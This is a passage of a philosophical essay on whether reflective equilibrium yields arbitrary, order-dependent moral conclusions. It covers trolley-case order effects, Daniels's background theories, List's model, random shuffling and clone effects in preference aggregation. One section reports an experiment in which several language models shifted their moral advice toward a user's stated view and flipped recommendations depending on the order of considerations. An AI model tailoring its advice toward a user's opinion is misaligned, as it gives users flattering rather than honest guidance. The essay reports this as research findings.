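McDonald and colleagues also combined 146 experiments (49,564 participants) that varied whether a description mentioned good outcomes, such as lives saved, or bad ones, such as lives lost. In studies that compared separate groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. These numbers don't apply directly to question order, which is a different manipulation, but the size of the correction is a reason for caution about published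 order effects, particularly those from small studies.

Order effects extend beyond trolley problems. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes five studies in which 1,023 people, mostly without legal training, decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases. Order affected both civil and criminal decisions. As with Push and Switch, it changed opinions about one case in a pair but not the other. Sometimes opinions moved away from the earlier decision instead of towards it, so a desire to be consistent can't be the whole explanation.

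Reflection may be unreliable even if order changes only a minority of judgments. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that even small framing effects on a minority of judgments would be a problem. One reason, which Schwitzgebel has given, is that philosophers combine many judgments. If each of five judgments had an independent 22% chance of depending on order, the chance that at least one did would be 71%. This is only a rough illustration, because real judgments aren't independent and a theory can often survive the loss of one.

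Order might also change how strongly people hold a view. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow argues that framing's effect on the strength of intuitions needs attention even if their content is fairly stable. If order affects confidence, a reasoner who settles conflicts by dropping the claim she trusts least could start with the same three claims on two occasions and drop a different one each time.

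### Language models and the order of considerations

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on language models, led from Google DeepMind and reported in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face, each with one consideration for an action and one against it. In one dilemma, someone organizing a charity event on a small budget asks whether to buy cheap supplies made in sweatshops.

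A scripted program played the user. It presented the two considerations in either order, in one message or two. In some conversations it also stated a view, made small talk about the weather or added a relevant new fact. It ended by asking what to do. Four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, each took part in 12,000 conversations.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored every answer from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it), with 0 for evenly balanced advice. On a sample of 50 questions per model, its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while the humans matched each other 94% of the time. To measure the effects of order and of the number of messages, Tennant and colleagues counted how often the recommendation switched between doing and not doing the action.

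| What varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Order of the two considerations | The recommendation flipped in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model |
| One message or two | The recommendation flipped in 10% to 24% of cases |
| The user's stated view | The average score of three models moved towards the user's view by 2% to 6.5% of the scale |
| Small talk about the weather | No meaningful change |

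The 6.5% figure measures how far the average score moved, not how many recommendations changed, so it is not comparable with the others. In individual cases the shift reached 75% of the scale. Only Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift towards the user.

When order mattered, the models usually favored whichever consideration came last. Order made a significant difference to a model's average score only when the considerations came in separate messages, not when both came in one. Separate messages may be harder for models for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Tennant and colleagues cite work in which models did up to 40% worse on tasks with checkable answers when the necessary information arrived over several turns.

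It is unclear how many of the flips were due to order. Tennant and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers as repeatable as possible, but acknowledge that some randomness remains. To limit costs, they ran each conversation with only one random seed per model, and they don't report how often an identical conversation produced a different recommendation. If that happened in 10% of cases, a flip rate of 13% would be very little evidence about the effect of order. The scoring adds some noise too, especially for answers close to 0.

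Noise can't explain the whole result, because random changes would favor the first consideration as often as the last, and all four models leaned clearly towards the last one when the considerations came separately. So there is good evidence that order matters in longer conversations, but the 13% to 22% range probably overstates how often order changes a recommendation. The percentages describe models from 2025 and early 2026 and may not hold for later ones.

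The results for these models can't be compared directly with those for the philosophers. The philosophers judged two cases in different orders, and their view of Switch followed what they had seen first. The models judged one case after hearing two considerations in different orders, and they favored what they heard last. Legal research offers a closer comparison with the models because it has often varied the order of evidence within a single case. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports that the results are mixed, but that most of the studies found that later evidence counts for more. The models may be quite similar to people in this respect.

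### From single judgments to endpoints

These experiments involve far less reflection than reflective equilibrium requires. Participants in the trolley studies typically spent less than a minute on each case, or one to two minutes if instructed to reflect, and the models answered after at most a handful of messages. Nobody asked the participants or the models to look for conflicts among their answers and revise those answers.

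Further reflection could remove the effect. Someone who rated Switch harshly because she had just read about Push might reconsider the next morning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they wouldn't expect Thomson herself to judge Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other, although they have found no level of expertise at which the effect disappears. In a preliminary look at published articles on the trolley problem, they also found no strong relationship between the order in which an author presents the cases and the view the author defends. This is weak evidence, because authors choose the order of presentation after making up their minds, and they may have first thought about the cases in a different order.

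Reflection could also make the effect larger. In law, an early decision can become a precedent that later courts follow even if they disagree with it, so the effect of the order in which cases happened to arise may persist in later cases. Something similar may happen in philosophy. Mike Otsuka has suggested that philosophers find it acceptable to turn the trolley in cases with a looping track partly because Thomson introduced the first such case alongside the ordinary trolley case. He thinks they might have reached the opposite view if they had first met a looping case alongside one like Push. The 2012 results on double effect also hint at amplification, since two pairs of cases shifted philosophers' views much more than one pair did, but that part of the study needs to be replicated before it can carry much weight.

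The simulated reasoners don't settle the matter, because it is unclear how often real people reopen their old decisions.

To study the endpoints of reflection, researchers would first record participants' judgments, their principles and their confidence in both. They would then vary the order of the cases and arguments, and let participants revise any answer until they could go through the whole set without wanting to change anything. The researchers would compare participants' positions during this process and at the end. If different orders produced large disagreements early on but small ones at the end, reflection would have removed most of the order effect.

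The study would also need to use the same order more than once. Suppose two runs in different orders differ on 25% of the final judgments, while two runs in the same order differ on 10%. Only the extra 15 percentage points would be evidence of an order effect. This comparison is easy with language models, which can start each conversation afresh, but people remember their earlier answers. Researchers could wait several months between runs, but participants might change their minds for other reasons in the meantime. Giving each order to a separate group avoids both problems, but it shows only the average effect of order, not how many people's judgments changed because of it.

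Finally, the researchers would need something like Scanlon's test to learn whether participants themselves considered the difference between their paths irrelevant. Without it, the researchers could measure path dependence but couldn't determine which endpoints were arbitrary.

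## Does bringing in rival background theories narrow the range of endpoints?

Background theories can narrow the range of endpoints, but only if a person has a stronger reason to accept one theory than to accept its rivals. That reason must be more than a restatement of the moral judgment she wanted to test. If several rival theories seem equally credible, each can lead her to a different endpoint. The debate is mostly philosophical argument, because the main computer model of reflective equilibrium holds its background theories fixed and doesn't test what happens when a reasoner brings in new ones.

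### Daniels's third element

Norman Daniels gave wide reflective equilibrium its standard form in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979, reprinted 1996). He criticized the view that a moral theory consists only of moral judgments and the principles that account for them. He argued that this view makes it very hard to justify one moral theory over another. He found it unattractive to claim that a philosopher's judgments have special authority or that her principles are self-evident. Requiring only that her judgments and principles be consistent wouldn't correct for the ways her class, her self-interest or a historical accident might have shaped those judgments.

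In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium, Daniels adds that one narrow equilibrium may be utilitarian, another Kantian and another libertarian. Each fits the judgments of the person who holds it, so fit can't show which one to accept. He contrasts this with grammar, because people ask whether someone should hold her moral principles but not whether she should have the rules a linguist has found behind her speech.

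Daniels therefore looks for coherence among three sets of beliefs: considered judgments, moral principles and background theories. Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, points out that the reasoner may begin with any of the three and move between them in any order. Adding background theories doesn't fix the order in which she reasons, so any narrowing of the endpoints has to come from the content of those theories.

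The third set, background theories, gives people with rival moral views something further to argue about. Rawls, for example, defends his principles of justice by claiming that people would choose them if they didn't know their own place in society. A utilitarian may ask why it matters what such people would choose. Rawls answers with a theory of persons as free and equal and accounts of fair procedures and of what principles of justice are for. His critics can attack any of these. Derek Parfit argued that personal identity is less deep than we think, so the boundaries between lives may matter less when we distribute benefits. If he is right, utilitarians have a better answer to the common objection that they treat a whole society like one person.

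Haji (1983), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium Theory and Moral Justification*, reconstructs Daniels's view as a series of levels. At the first level, the reasoner matches principles to her considered judgments. Several sets of principles may fit about equally well, so she needs moral background theories, such as a theory of the person, to show that one set is more acceptable. She tests those theories against further considered judgments and against empirical theories of society and moral development. According to Haji, Daniels concedes that someone with better background theories than Rawls's could rightly replace Rawls's imagined choice with another way of selecting principles.

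Daniels wrote that wide reflective equilibrium "may render theory acceptance in ethics a more tractable problem", and that, if so, it might help with old worries about objectivity. The hope is that people who can't settle a moral dispute directly can make progress on a question about persons or societies, which is much weaker than a prediction that they will agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniels was also more tentative than some other defenders of the method about treating it as a source of evidence for objective moral truth.

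Rawls at first seemed to think that everyone might reach the same wide equilibrium, but he gave this up in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He had come to believe that free people who reason about complicated questions from different experiences will go on holding different philosophical and religious views. In a 1974 passage quoted in Harvard University's course handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), he had already allowed that a "plurality of conceptions" might survive every reasonable argument.

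### The independence constraint

A background theory can't help someone choose between principles if she accepts the theory only because she already likes one of the principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a person who holds four beliefs:

1. No one should be very badly off. (This is a considered judgment.)
2. Justice requires that no one be very badly off. (This is a principle.)
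3. No one should be badly off except through a genuine choice of their own. (This is a background theory called luck egalitarianism.)
4. No one is responsible for their choices. (This is a background theory called hard determinism.)

Beliefs 3 and 4 together imply the principle. But they give it no support beyond the original judgment if she accepts hard determinism (belief 4) only because she can't bear the thought that someone might deserve to be very badly off. In that case, if she gave up the original judgment, she would have no reason to accept belief 4. Belief 3 alone wouldn't support the principle, because it allows people to be very badly off through their own choices.

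Daniels's independence constraint excludes such cases. It requires the judgments that constrain the background theories and those that constrain the principles to differ in some "interesting, nontrivial portions", which allows some overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stricter version, in which no judgment may constrain both.

The constraint also addresses what Daniels calls accidental generalizations. Every coin in someone's pocket may be silver, but that is an accident, whereas a wider theory of metals explains why copper conducts electricity. In the same way, a moral principle may fit all of someone's judgments only because of the cases she happened to consider. Other cases would have led her to another principle, so her endpoint is arbitrary if she thinks the choice of cases was irrelevant. If a theory she accepts on other grounds supports the same principle, the fit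 is less likely to be an accident.

The Harvard University handout considers two readings of what it means for a judgment to "constrain" a theory. On the first, a judgment constrains the principles if they have to account for it. But the principles are supposed to account for all of a person's considered judgments, so none would be left to support the background theories independently. On the second, a judgment constrains a theory if the person once revised the theory because it conflicted with that judgment. This is awkward for a remedy against path dependence, because two people with exactly the same beliefs could differ in whether they satisfy the constraint just because they made their revisions in a different order.

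A better test is whether she would still accept the background theory if she gave up the judgments that favor the principle. The hard determinist in the example would not. This test concerns her present reasons, so two people with the same beliefs and reasons get the same result however they arrived at them.

### Is the constraint needed, and is it enough?

D. W. Haslett objected in 1987 that the constraint encourages an artificial maneuver. A philosopher could leave out some of her judgments when she looks for principles, then use them to support a background theory and claim that these judgments are independent. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, replies that this misunderstands the constraint. If a judgment supports the principles, the philosopher must count it as support for them and can't also use it to support a background theory, even if that leaves the theory unsupported.

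This reply works against deliberate holding back, but less well when a judgment bears on both a principle and a background theory, because she has to decide where to count it. Daniels's looser version avoids that difficulty by allowing some overlap, but he doesn't say how much.

Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary. He argues that someone who invents background theories to fit her moral judgments isn't following the method. This answers the worry about deliberate cheating, but a person can also rely on the same judgment twice without noticing. DePaul also argues that considering enough cases could expose accidental generalizations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Margaret Holmgren in support of combining more cases with independent theories.

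It makes sense to combine considering more cases with bringing in background theories, because they correct different errors. Daniels gives an example in which considering more cases is enough on its own. Many people think that rationing medical treatment by age is as bad as rationing it by race. On considering more cases, they may notice that everyone ages but people don't change race, so a policy that treats the old and the young differently could still treat everyone equally over a lifetime. But suppose someone's reactions to killing all depend on whether the killer touches the victim. She could consider a hundred such cases and find a principle that fits them all. She would suspect that something had gone wrong only if she had a theory of how her reactions arise.

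The constraint is still too weak to guarantee that an endpoint isn't arbitrary. The woman whose charming uncle persuaded her to accept a moral judgment may also have been persuaded by him to accept a theory of human nature that supports it. She may have formed the two beliefs on different evenings and for different reasons, and she would keep either if she gave up the other. Daniels's constraint requires the beliefs to be independent in content, not in origin, so they satisfy it even though both depend on the uncle's charm.

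### What a background theory can do

The clearest way a background theory can reduce arbitrariness is by breaking a tie between principles, such as the tie between P and Q in the computer model. If the reasoner has independent grounds for a theory that supports one of them, she can choose that principle for a reason instead of relying on a random draw, which she considers irrelevant.

A theory can also discredit a judgment. In a 2001 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like pushing the man than cases like diverting the trolley. Singer uses such findings to support his evolutionary argument against our horror at pushing.

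Emotion alone doesn't discredit a judgment, though. According to the Harvard University handout, an outraged person may recognize a serious wrong more accurately than a calm one. So besides the brain scans, Singer needs the moral premise that the features that trigger the emotion don't matter morally.

Folke Tersman suggests two ways of handling Singer's argument within reflective equilibrium. The reasoner can exclude the suspect judgments from the start, or admit them and revise them later. These may lead to different endpoints. If she admits her horror at pushing, she might adopt the doctrine of double effect to explain it. When she later reads Singer and discounts the horror, she may well keep the doctrine, because by now it seems plausible in its own right. To remove the horror's influence, she would have to re-examine everything it once supported.

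Psychology can similarly expose order effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person who learns about them can take "compensatory measures". But learning that her opinion about diverting the trolley depends on which case came first doesn't show which opinion is correct. It may only give her grounds for less confidence in both, in which case she still needs something besides the psychological theory to reduce the arbitrariness.

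### Three theories about the trolley

The reasoner with the three trolley claims had no background theories. Her claims were that you may divert the trolley (A), that if you may divert it you may push the man (B), and that you may not push him (C). Suppose she now considers three theories that would each remove one claim:

- The using theory: it is worse to use a person to stop a threat than to redirect the threat towards him. Pushing uses the man's body to stop the trolley, while diverting only redirects it. Permission to divert therefore doesn't extend to pushing, and B is false.
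- The evolved-reaction theory: our horror at pushing is a response to close-up violence and has no moral significance. This doesn't prove that C is false, but it leaves her with nothing to set against A and B.
- The fair-cost theory: you may not impose a cost on someone else that you would refuse to bear yourself. If she wouldn't turn the trolley on herself, she may not turn it on a stranger, and A is false.

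If she accepts exactly one theory before she starts, she removes one claim, the other two are consistent, and she reaches the same endpoint in all six orders. If several theories seem equally credible and she has to pick one, each leads to a different endpoint, though the endpoints may still support the same action.

| Theories she finds equally credible | Possible endpoints | Verdict common to all the endpoints |
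|---|---|---|
| Any one alone | 1 | Verdicts on both diverting and pushing |
| Using and evolved reaction | 2 | She may divert |
| Using and fair cost | 2 | She may not push |
| Evolved reaction and fair cost | 2 | None on either act |
| All three | 3 | None on either act |

The second and third rows show that widening can be useful even if it doesn't produce a single endpoint. Someone who only needs to know whether to divert the trolley can stop once the fair-cost theory is ruled out, because the other two both permit it. But when all three remain, she is no better off than before. If she accepts the first theory she meets and rejects its rivals, the six possible orders in which she could meet them lead to the same three endpoints, with two orders leading to each.

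To make progress, she has to find out whether the theories are equally credible. The independence constraint helps because it requires her to consider cases other than the trolley ones. If she favors the using theory only because she would divert the trolley and wouldn't push someone in front of it, the theory only restates A and C. It has better support if she also thinks that a doctor may give a dying patient painkillers that could shorten his life, but may not kill a healthy patient for his organs.

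A trolley case with a looping track seems to provide independent evidence against the using theory. Diverting the trolley saves the five only because it hits the one person and stops, yet many philosophers find diverting it acceptable. But if Mike Otsuka is right about looping tracks, judgments about this case are also subject to an order effect.

The evolved-reaction theory has support from psychology, but its moral premise needs a defense. Someone who accepts the using theory can agree that it doesn't matter morally how long people have been able to kill in a certain way, and still insist that pushing uses the man while diverting doesn't. Singer's argument then discredits her horror at pushing him but doesn't address this reason. She might test the fair-cost theory on someone who won't give their own money to a famine charity and takes a stranger's to donate instead. The theory explains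 part of what seems wrong with that, but so does the simpler view that stealing is wrong.

None of these arguments is decisive, but they show that narrowing the range of endpoints would require her to find one theory better supported regardless of which she examines first. She would then have a single endpoint and a reason for it.

### Why more theory can lead to more endpoints

In practice, she may never find such a theory, because she chooses her background theories through reflection too. Holmgren (1989), in *The Wide and Narrow of Reflective Equilibrium*, notes that Daniels never assumes these theories are free of moral claims. Daniels explains in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Rawls's background theories are themselves moral, and that justifying the principles from wholly non-moral theories would turn the method into a search for foundations. So someone who doubts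 Rawls's principles can also doubt his theory of persons, perhaps for the same reasons.

Even the non-moral theories can change during reflection. The Harvard University handout observes that Daniels allows this and that Rawls never explicitly mentions it. A reasoner who is certain that pushing is wrong might therefore reject the evolutionary psychology that threatens her certainty. This could be reasonable if the psychology is weak. But a theory narrows her endpoints only if she is committed to it strongly enough to keep it when it conflicts with her moral views.

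The set of relevant theories is also enormous. A theory of justice may depend on a theory of persons, which may depend on theories of mind and causation, each with its own rivals. According to the handout, Daniels may therefore have "smuggled all the rest of philosophy" into the method. As the amount to consider grows, a person's endpoint may depend more on what she happens to have read.

Each new theory may also conflict with something she already believes, and Daniels's method doesn't specify what to revise. According to the handout, she can choose arbitrarily, make the change that seems most reasonable to her, or make the change that really is most reasonable. If order affects what seems reasonable to her, it also affects the second option. The third option would solve the problem, but she needs a way to identify that change. If she has no good way to choose, extra theories give her more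 chances to choose badly.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations suggest that background theories might drive a reasoner's endpoints apart, as extra intuitions did in their model. However, a theory can also guide the resolution of a conflict, which those random intuitions couldn't do. Baumgaertner and Lassiter remark that the distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium doesn't explain why reasoners would converge.

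Researchers could test this by giving a simulated reasoner the same starting judgments with and without rival background theories that it can revise. They should compare the endpoints only on the original moral questions. Otherwise, two endpoints that agreed about the trolley problem but differed about free will would count as divergent, which would bias the test against finding that the theories narrow the range.

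### Radical changes of mind

DePaul believes Daniels's picture leaves out an important way people change their minds. On what he calls the conservative interpretation, a reasoner revises a belief only because it conflicts with something she believes more firmly. Her starting beliefs and her confidence in them then determine the result, and "perhaps a machine" could work it out. On DePaul's radical interpretation, she can also find a rival view compelling in its own right, even if it contradicts much of what she firmly believed. In an encyclopedia entry on the method, DePaul observes that such conversions are easy to find in novels and biographies.

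Knight accepts the radical version and adds that experiences other than argument can justify a change. In his example, watching a film about the daily lives of Black working-class women may correct for the limits of a white middle-class man's upbringing. Knight also wants people to combine the parts of different theories that they find most attractive, instead of choosing among a few complete theories.

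These proposals reduce one kind of arbitrariness but risk increasing another. The conservative reasoner can reach few endpoints from a given set of beliefs, but where she ends up still depends on whoever shaped those beliefs. The radical reasoner can escape her upbringing, but she may become a Marxist or a follower of Nietzsche depending on which she reads first. Allowing hybrid views makes a short list less restrictive, but it also gives her many more views that might fit her judgments equally well.

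DePaul's ideal partly answers this worry. A person has reached wide equilibrium in his sense only if she would find no alternative more compelling on reflection. Someone who would abandon Marx after reading Nietzsche hasn't reached it. But two views could each pass this test if adopting either one first made the other less attractive. And no one can check every alternative, so no one can be sure of having reached the ideal.

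Different people could hold an even wider range of views in wide equilibrium. DePaul thinks that, given the right starting beliefs and enough stubbornness in holding them, a person could end up with almost any view, and he doubts that everyone would converge. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a related objection in 2010. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a person could sincerely judge that killing at random is morally required, and this would have to count as a considered judgment under the standard method.

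A more ambitious rule would exclude unjustified beliefs before reflection begins. Defenders of the method usually reply that this would settle in advance what reflection is supposed to decide. Knight compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism, who may follow the usual procedures and still reach unreasonable conclusions. The comparison makes the method look no worse than science, but it also implies that wide reflection can lead someone to the same terrible view every time, so a single endpoint isn't evidence that her starting point was sound.

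### Does the method settle anything?

Critics complain that wide reflective equilibrium absorbs every objection. If Singer argues that moral intuitions are unreliable, its defenders can add his argument to the background theories and keep using the method. Singer calls it "close to vacuous". Joseph Raz says it isn't a method at all, because it only tells us to have the usual arguments about which theories are better.

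T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, thinks this charge of emptiness is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. Wide reflection lets in every possible source of justification, and he compares it to a "level playing field". But it is incompatible with the view that some class of judgments or principles is justified on another basis before reflection begins, and with the view that we should leave some class of considered judgments out of the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that several of the method's critics defend approaches it excludes. Richard Brandt, for example, wanted to choose moral principles using only desires that have survived criticism by facts and logic, without appealing to moral intuitions.

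Scanlon's reply shows that the method has some content, but that content doesn't help someone whose reflection could reach several endpoints. It excludes only views about how to justify moral beliefs. On Scanlon's account, the using, evolved-reaction and fair-cost theories are all open to consideration, and the method's rules favor none of them. Any reason to prefer one has to come from a particular argument about persons, evolution or fairness. So it is misleading to credit wide reflective equilibrium itself with narrowing the range. The method's advice to look for such arguments is good, but following it doesn't guarantee finding one.

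### Short lists

A reasoner can also get a single endpoint by considering very few theories. Suppose three students each reflect on the trolley problem after taking a different ethics course. One has read only about the using theory, another only about evolved reactions, and the third only about fair costs. Each student considers the three claims in every order, and the order never changes her endpoint. But the students reach different endpoints because they took different courses, even though each might conclude that background theories have eliminated path dependence from her reasoning.

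Short lists of rival theories are unavoidable, and Daniels recommends testing one's beliefs only against "some leading alternatives". The narrowing is justified if the person reflecting has considered the strongest rivals she could find and rejected them for reasons that don't depend on the judgments in dispute or on which theory she met first. If reading one more book would reopen endpoints she had ruled out, the narrowing is a result of the short list.

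She can check this to some extent by looking for a theory that would justify restoring each claim she has dropped. If she dropped C because of Singer, she should read Kamm before concluding that she may push the man. This protects her from the more common problem of having heard only one side, though not from arguments that no one has thought of yet.

She should also watch for very small differences in credibility. If the using theory seems slightly better than its two rivals, she will choose it every time, and her endpoint will look as firm as if the rivals had no support. Adding a theory then removes the variation without giving her much reason to favor that endpoint, so she should remember how close the choice was.

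### Language models and a fixed list of principles

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares Daniels's method with the way companies train large language models to behave well. He likens the text a model first learns from to a person's unexamined moral judgments, people's rankings of its answers to considered judgments, and the patterns of behavior it learns to principles. The background theories include ethical theories, scientific knowledge and any written "constitution". Brophy's main example is Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique in which a model criticizes and revises its answers according to such a document.

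Brophy recommends wide reflective equilibrium to improve and justify this training. He argues that designers often treat a constitution as fixed, whereas in wide equilibrium they could revise it when it conflicts with a particular judgment. He also suggests having several models argue from different moral perspectives. These proposals are preliminary, and he reports no experiment testing whether they lead to fewer endpoints.

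The comparison has trouble meeting the independence constraint because Brophy's table lists constitutional principles under both moral principles and background theories. If the same document fills both roles, it can't give itself independent support. Brophy acknowledges the related point that people are supposed to have independent grounds for their background theories, whereas a constitution is an instruction from the designers.

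Brophy accepts that the process could have several equilibria and proposes comparing them by explanatory power, scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. That helps if one equilibrium is better by every standard, but otherwise someone has to decide how much each standard matters. A fixed constitution might make a model's answers more uniform, but so would many other constitutions that lead to different answers. To learn whether the uniformity is justified, the designers would have to compare their constitution with serious rivals and give reasons for choosing it that don't depend on the answers they already wanted.

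## What does shuffling the order of questions achieve?

Shuffling the questions stops anyone from steering a person's reflection by choosing the order. Her endpoint still depends just as much on the order, because a different one might have led her elsewhere. A random order isn't neutral either, since including several versions of one question changes her chance of reaching each endpoint.

All this concerns a single shuffle, in which she draws one order at random and reflects once. People also use "randomizing" for two other procedures. One is balancing the orders, which means reflecting many times and putting each question early as often as late. The other is re-asking, which means going back to earlier questions after seeing later ones.

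### When order can matter

List (2004), in *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*, worked out when order can change a result. A person in his model has an initial disposition on each claim, the verdict she would give if she considered it alone. Like the simple reasoner with the three trolley claims, she takes the claims one at a time and follows her disposition on each unless the claims she has already accepted imply a different verdict.

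List proved that two orders of questions can lead a person to opposite verdicts on the same claim if and only if the claims she is disposed to accept can't all be true. If they can all be true but she isn't disposed to accept everything they imply, the order can still determine whether she reaches a verdict on some claim, but not which verdict she reaches.

In the working paper behind the article, List (2002) gives the example of someone who finds five claims plausible:

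- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If they should be free to decide, compulsory national service isn't justifiable.
- National service reduces crime by young people.
- If it reduces crime, it is justifiable.
- National service is justifiable.

If he starts with freedom, he rejects national service and ends up denying that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he accepts national service and ends up denying that young people should be free to decide. He has the same convictions both times and makes only valid inferences.

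The order of questions can matter for most of the people who need reflective equilibrium, since they turn to it largely because their judgments conflict. List thinks the solution for an individual "may seem fairly simple", because someone whose dispositions are consistent and who accepts what they imply is immune to order effects. But inconsistencies are hard to notice, as Gold and List (2004) explain in *Framing as Path Dependence*. A person who never accepts both a claim and its denial can still hold beliefs that conflict when combined. To find every conflict, she would have to work out what each combination of her beliefs implies, and she would still have to decide which beliefs to give up.

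A single shuffle doesn't change her dispositions or how she handles conflicts. The six orders of the trolley claims still lead to three endpoints, and the order is now random. By her own standards, a random draw is irrelevant to whether she may push a man off a bridge, so her endpoint is still arbitrary.

List's model may understate the problem because it assumes that her dispositions stay fixed. The experiments on philosophers suggest that thinking about pushing may make diverting the trolley seem worse. If it does, order could also matter to someone whose verdicts would all be consistent if she considered each case on its own.

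### Who can exploit the order

Anyone who knows the reasoner's dispositions and controls the order of the questions can choose her endpoint. Someone who wants her to approve of pushing the man only has to ask about A and B before C. Shuffling the questions prevents this. It also keeps the reasoner from starting with whichever case supports the view she hopes to keep, as she might if she chose the order herself.

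Committees are more vulnerable to order effects than individuals, because the order of questions can change a committee's decisions even if every member is consistent. List imagines a government of three people who each want to raise spending on a different two of education, health care and defence, so each increase has a majority. All three members agree that the government can't afford all three increases without raising taxes, which they all oppose. If they vote on taxes first, they have to turn down whichever increase comes last. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and then have to raise taxes against everyone's wishes.

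Members can also exploit an order that someone else has chosen. Suppose the government has rejected a tax rise and will vote on education, health care and defence in turn. A member who cares most about defence could vote against health care, which she supports, to leave money for defence. She could still do this if the government shuffled the agenda but published it in advance. Drawing each item at random just before the vote on it would make this harder.

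People can also rig the draw. Elster (1987) tells in *Taming Chance* how Darius and his rivals agreed that the throne should go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius had arranged for his horse to meet a mare there. A reasoner can cheat more easily by redrawing until she gets an order she likes, so she should commit to the first draw.

### Keeping out bad reasons

In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Stone (2010) argues that the main arguments for deciding things by lot all depend on a single "sanitizing effect". A lottery makes no use of reasons, so neither bad nor good reasons can influence the result. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his later book, *The Luck of the Draw*, Stone holds that a lottery should be used only when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones.

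Shuffling the questions passes this test if someone has a stake in the answer and nobody has a good reason to prefer a particular order. But shuffling only keeps bad reasons out of the choice of order, and doesn't give the reasoner any reason to believe the endpoint she reaches.

This is a bigger drawback for beliefs than for the goods people usually distribute by lot. Suppose a hospital draws lots between two patients who need a kidney equally badly. Spiekermann argues in *Good reasons for losers* that the justification to the loser must include a true statement that the result could easily have gone the other way. That statement helps to justify who gets the kidney, but someone who has just concluded that she may push a man off a bridge would be alarmed to learn that she could easily have concluded the opposite.

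California assigns ballot order at random. This is fair to the candidates in one sense, since none of them can arrange to be listed first, but some still win office because of where their names appear. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, found that candidates listed first in the state's city council and school board races won four to five percentage points more often than they would have without an order effect.

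A single shuffle can hide arbitrariness, depending on what people do with it. If an adviser reports one endpoint and adds that she randomized the order, her clients may think that the order had no influence. But if she draws a new order each time, a client who asks twice may get two answers and discover that the answer depends on the order. A fixed order would give him the same answer every time, though it has the advantage of treating clients with the same judgments alike.

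### Three versions of the same claim

A uniform shuffle gives every order the same chance, which sounds neutral. With the three trolley claims, the reasoner drops each claim a third of the time. Now suppose the list has three near-identical versions of C: you may not push the man off a footbridge, off a railway bridge or off a road bridge. B is now the claim that if you may divert the trolley, you may push him off any of the three bridges. She would accept each of the five claims on its own, but A and B together contradict every version of C.

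She drops C only if she accepts both A and B before she meets any version of it, so A and B have to take the first two places. The chance that one of them comes first is 2/5, and the chance that the other comes second is then 1/4, so she drops C 10% of the time. In all other orders, she has already accepted a version of C when she reaches the later of A and B, so she drops that later claim. A and B are equally likely to come later, so she drops each of them 45% of the time.

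With *k* versions of C, the chance that she drops it is 2/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)).

| Versions of C on the list | Drops C: she may divert and push | Drops B: she may divert but not push | Drops A: she may do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 17% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 49% | 49% |

Her moral views are essentially the same in every row, so someone who can no longer choose the order of the questions can still influence her by writing the list.

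Having more judgments on one side is sometimes a good reason to favor it. If she objected to pushing the man, and for separate reasons to killing a patient for his organs, the two objections together would give her more evidence against killing one person to save five than either would alone. A second bridge case adds almost no evidence, because anyone who objects to pushing the man off the first bridge will also object to pushing him off the second.

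Double counting can be harder to spot than this. In the national service example, 92 of the 120 possible orders lead to the conclusion that national service is justifiable. The person can reach that conclusion directly, because it seems plausible to him, or through the argument about crime, but he can reach the opposite conclusion only through the argument about freedom. If national service seems plausible to him only because he thinks it reduces crime, the shuffle counts that reason twice.

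Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Elster describes a case in which Atlantic City drew jurors at random from a list of about 180,000 names, although only 130,000 people were in the relevant age group. Almost 40% of those people had two chances of being selected. The court held that this and other faults in the process violated the defendant's right to a representative jury.

### Grouping similar cases

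The obvious solution is to group near-identical claims and shuffle the groups. The three versions of C then share one place in the order, and the reasoner again drops each claim a third of the time.

A related problem arises in training language models. Companies ask people which of two answers they prefer and use the choices to score every answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of an answer can substantially change the scores that a standard method produces. In a small test with simulated judges, descriptions of Paris that were about romance scored highest. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, descriptions about art scored highest.

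Their solution is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then split the weight that one of them would have had alone, and the scores hardly changed in the Paris test. But someone still has to decide how to measure closeness and what the space of possible answers includes, and Procaccia and colleagues note that other weightings could also work.

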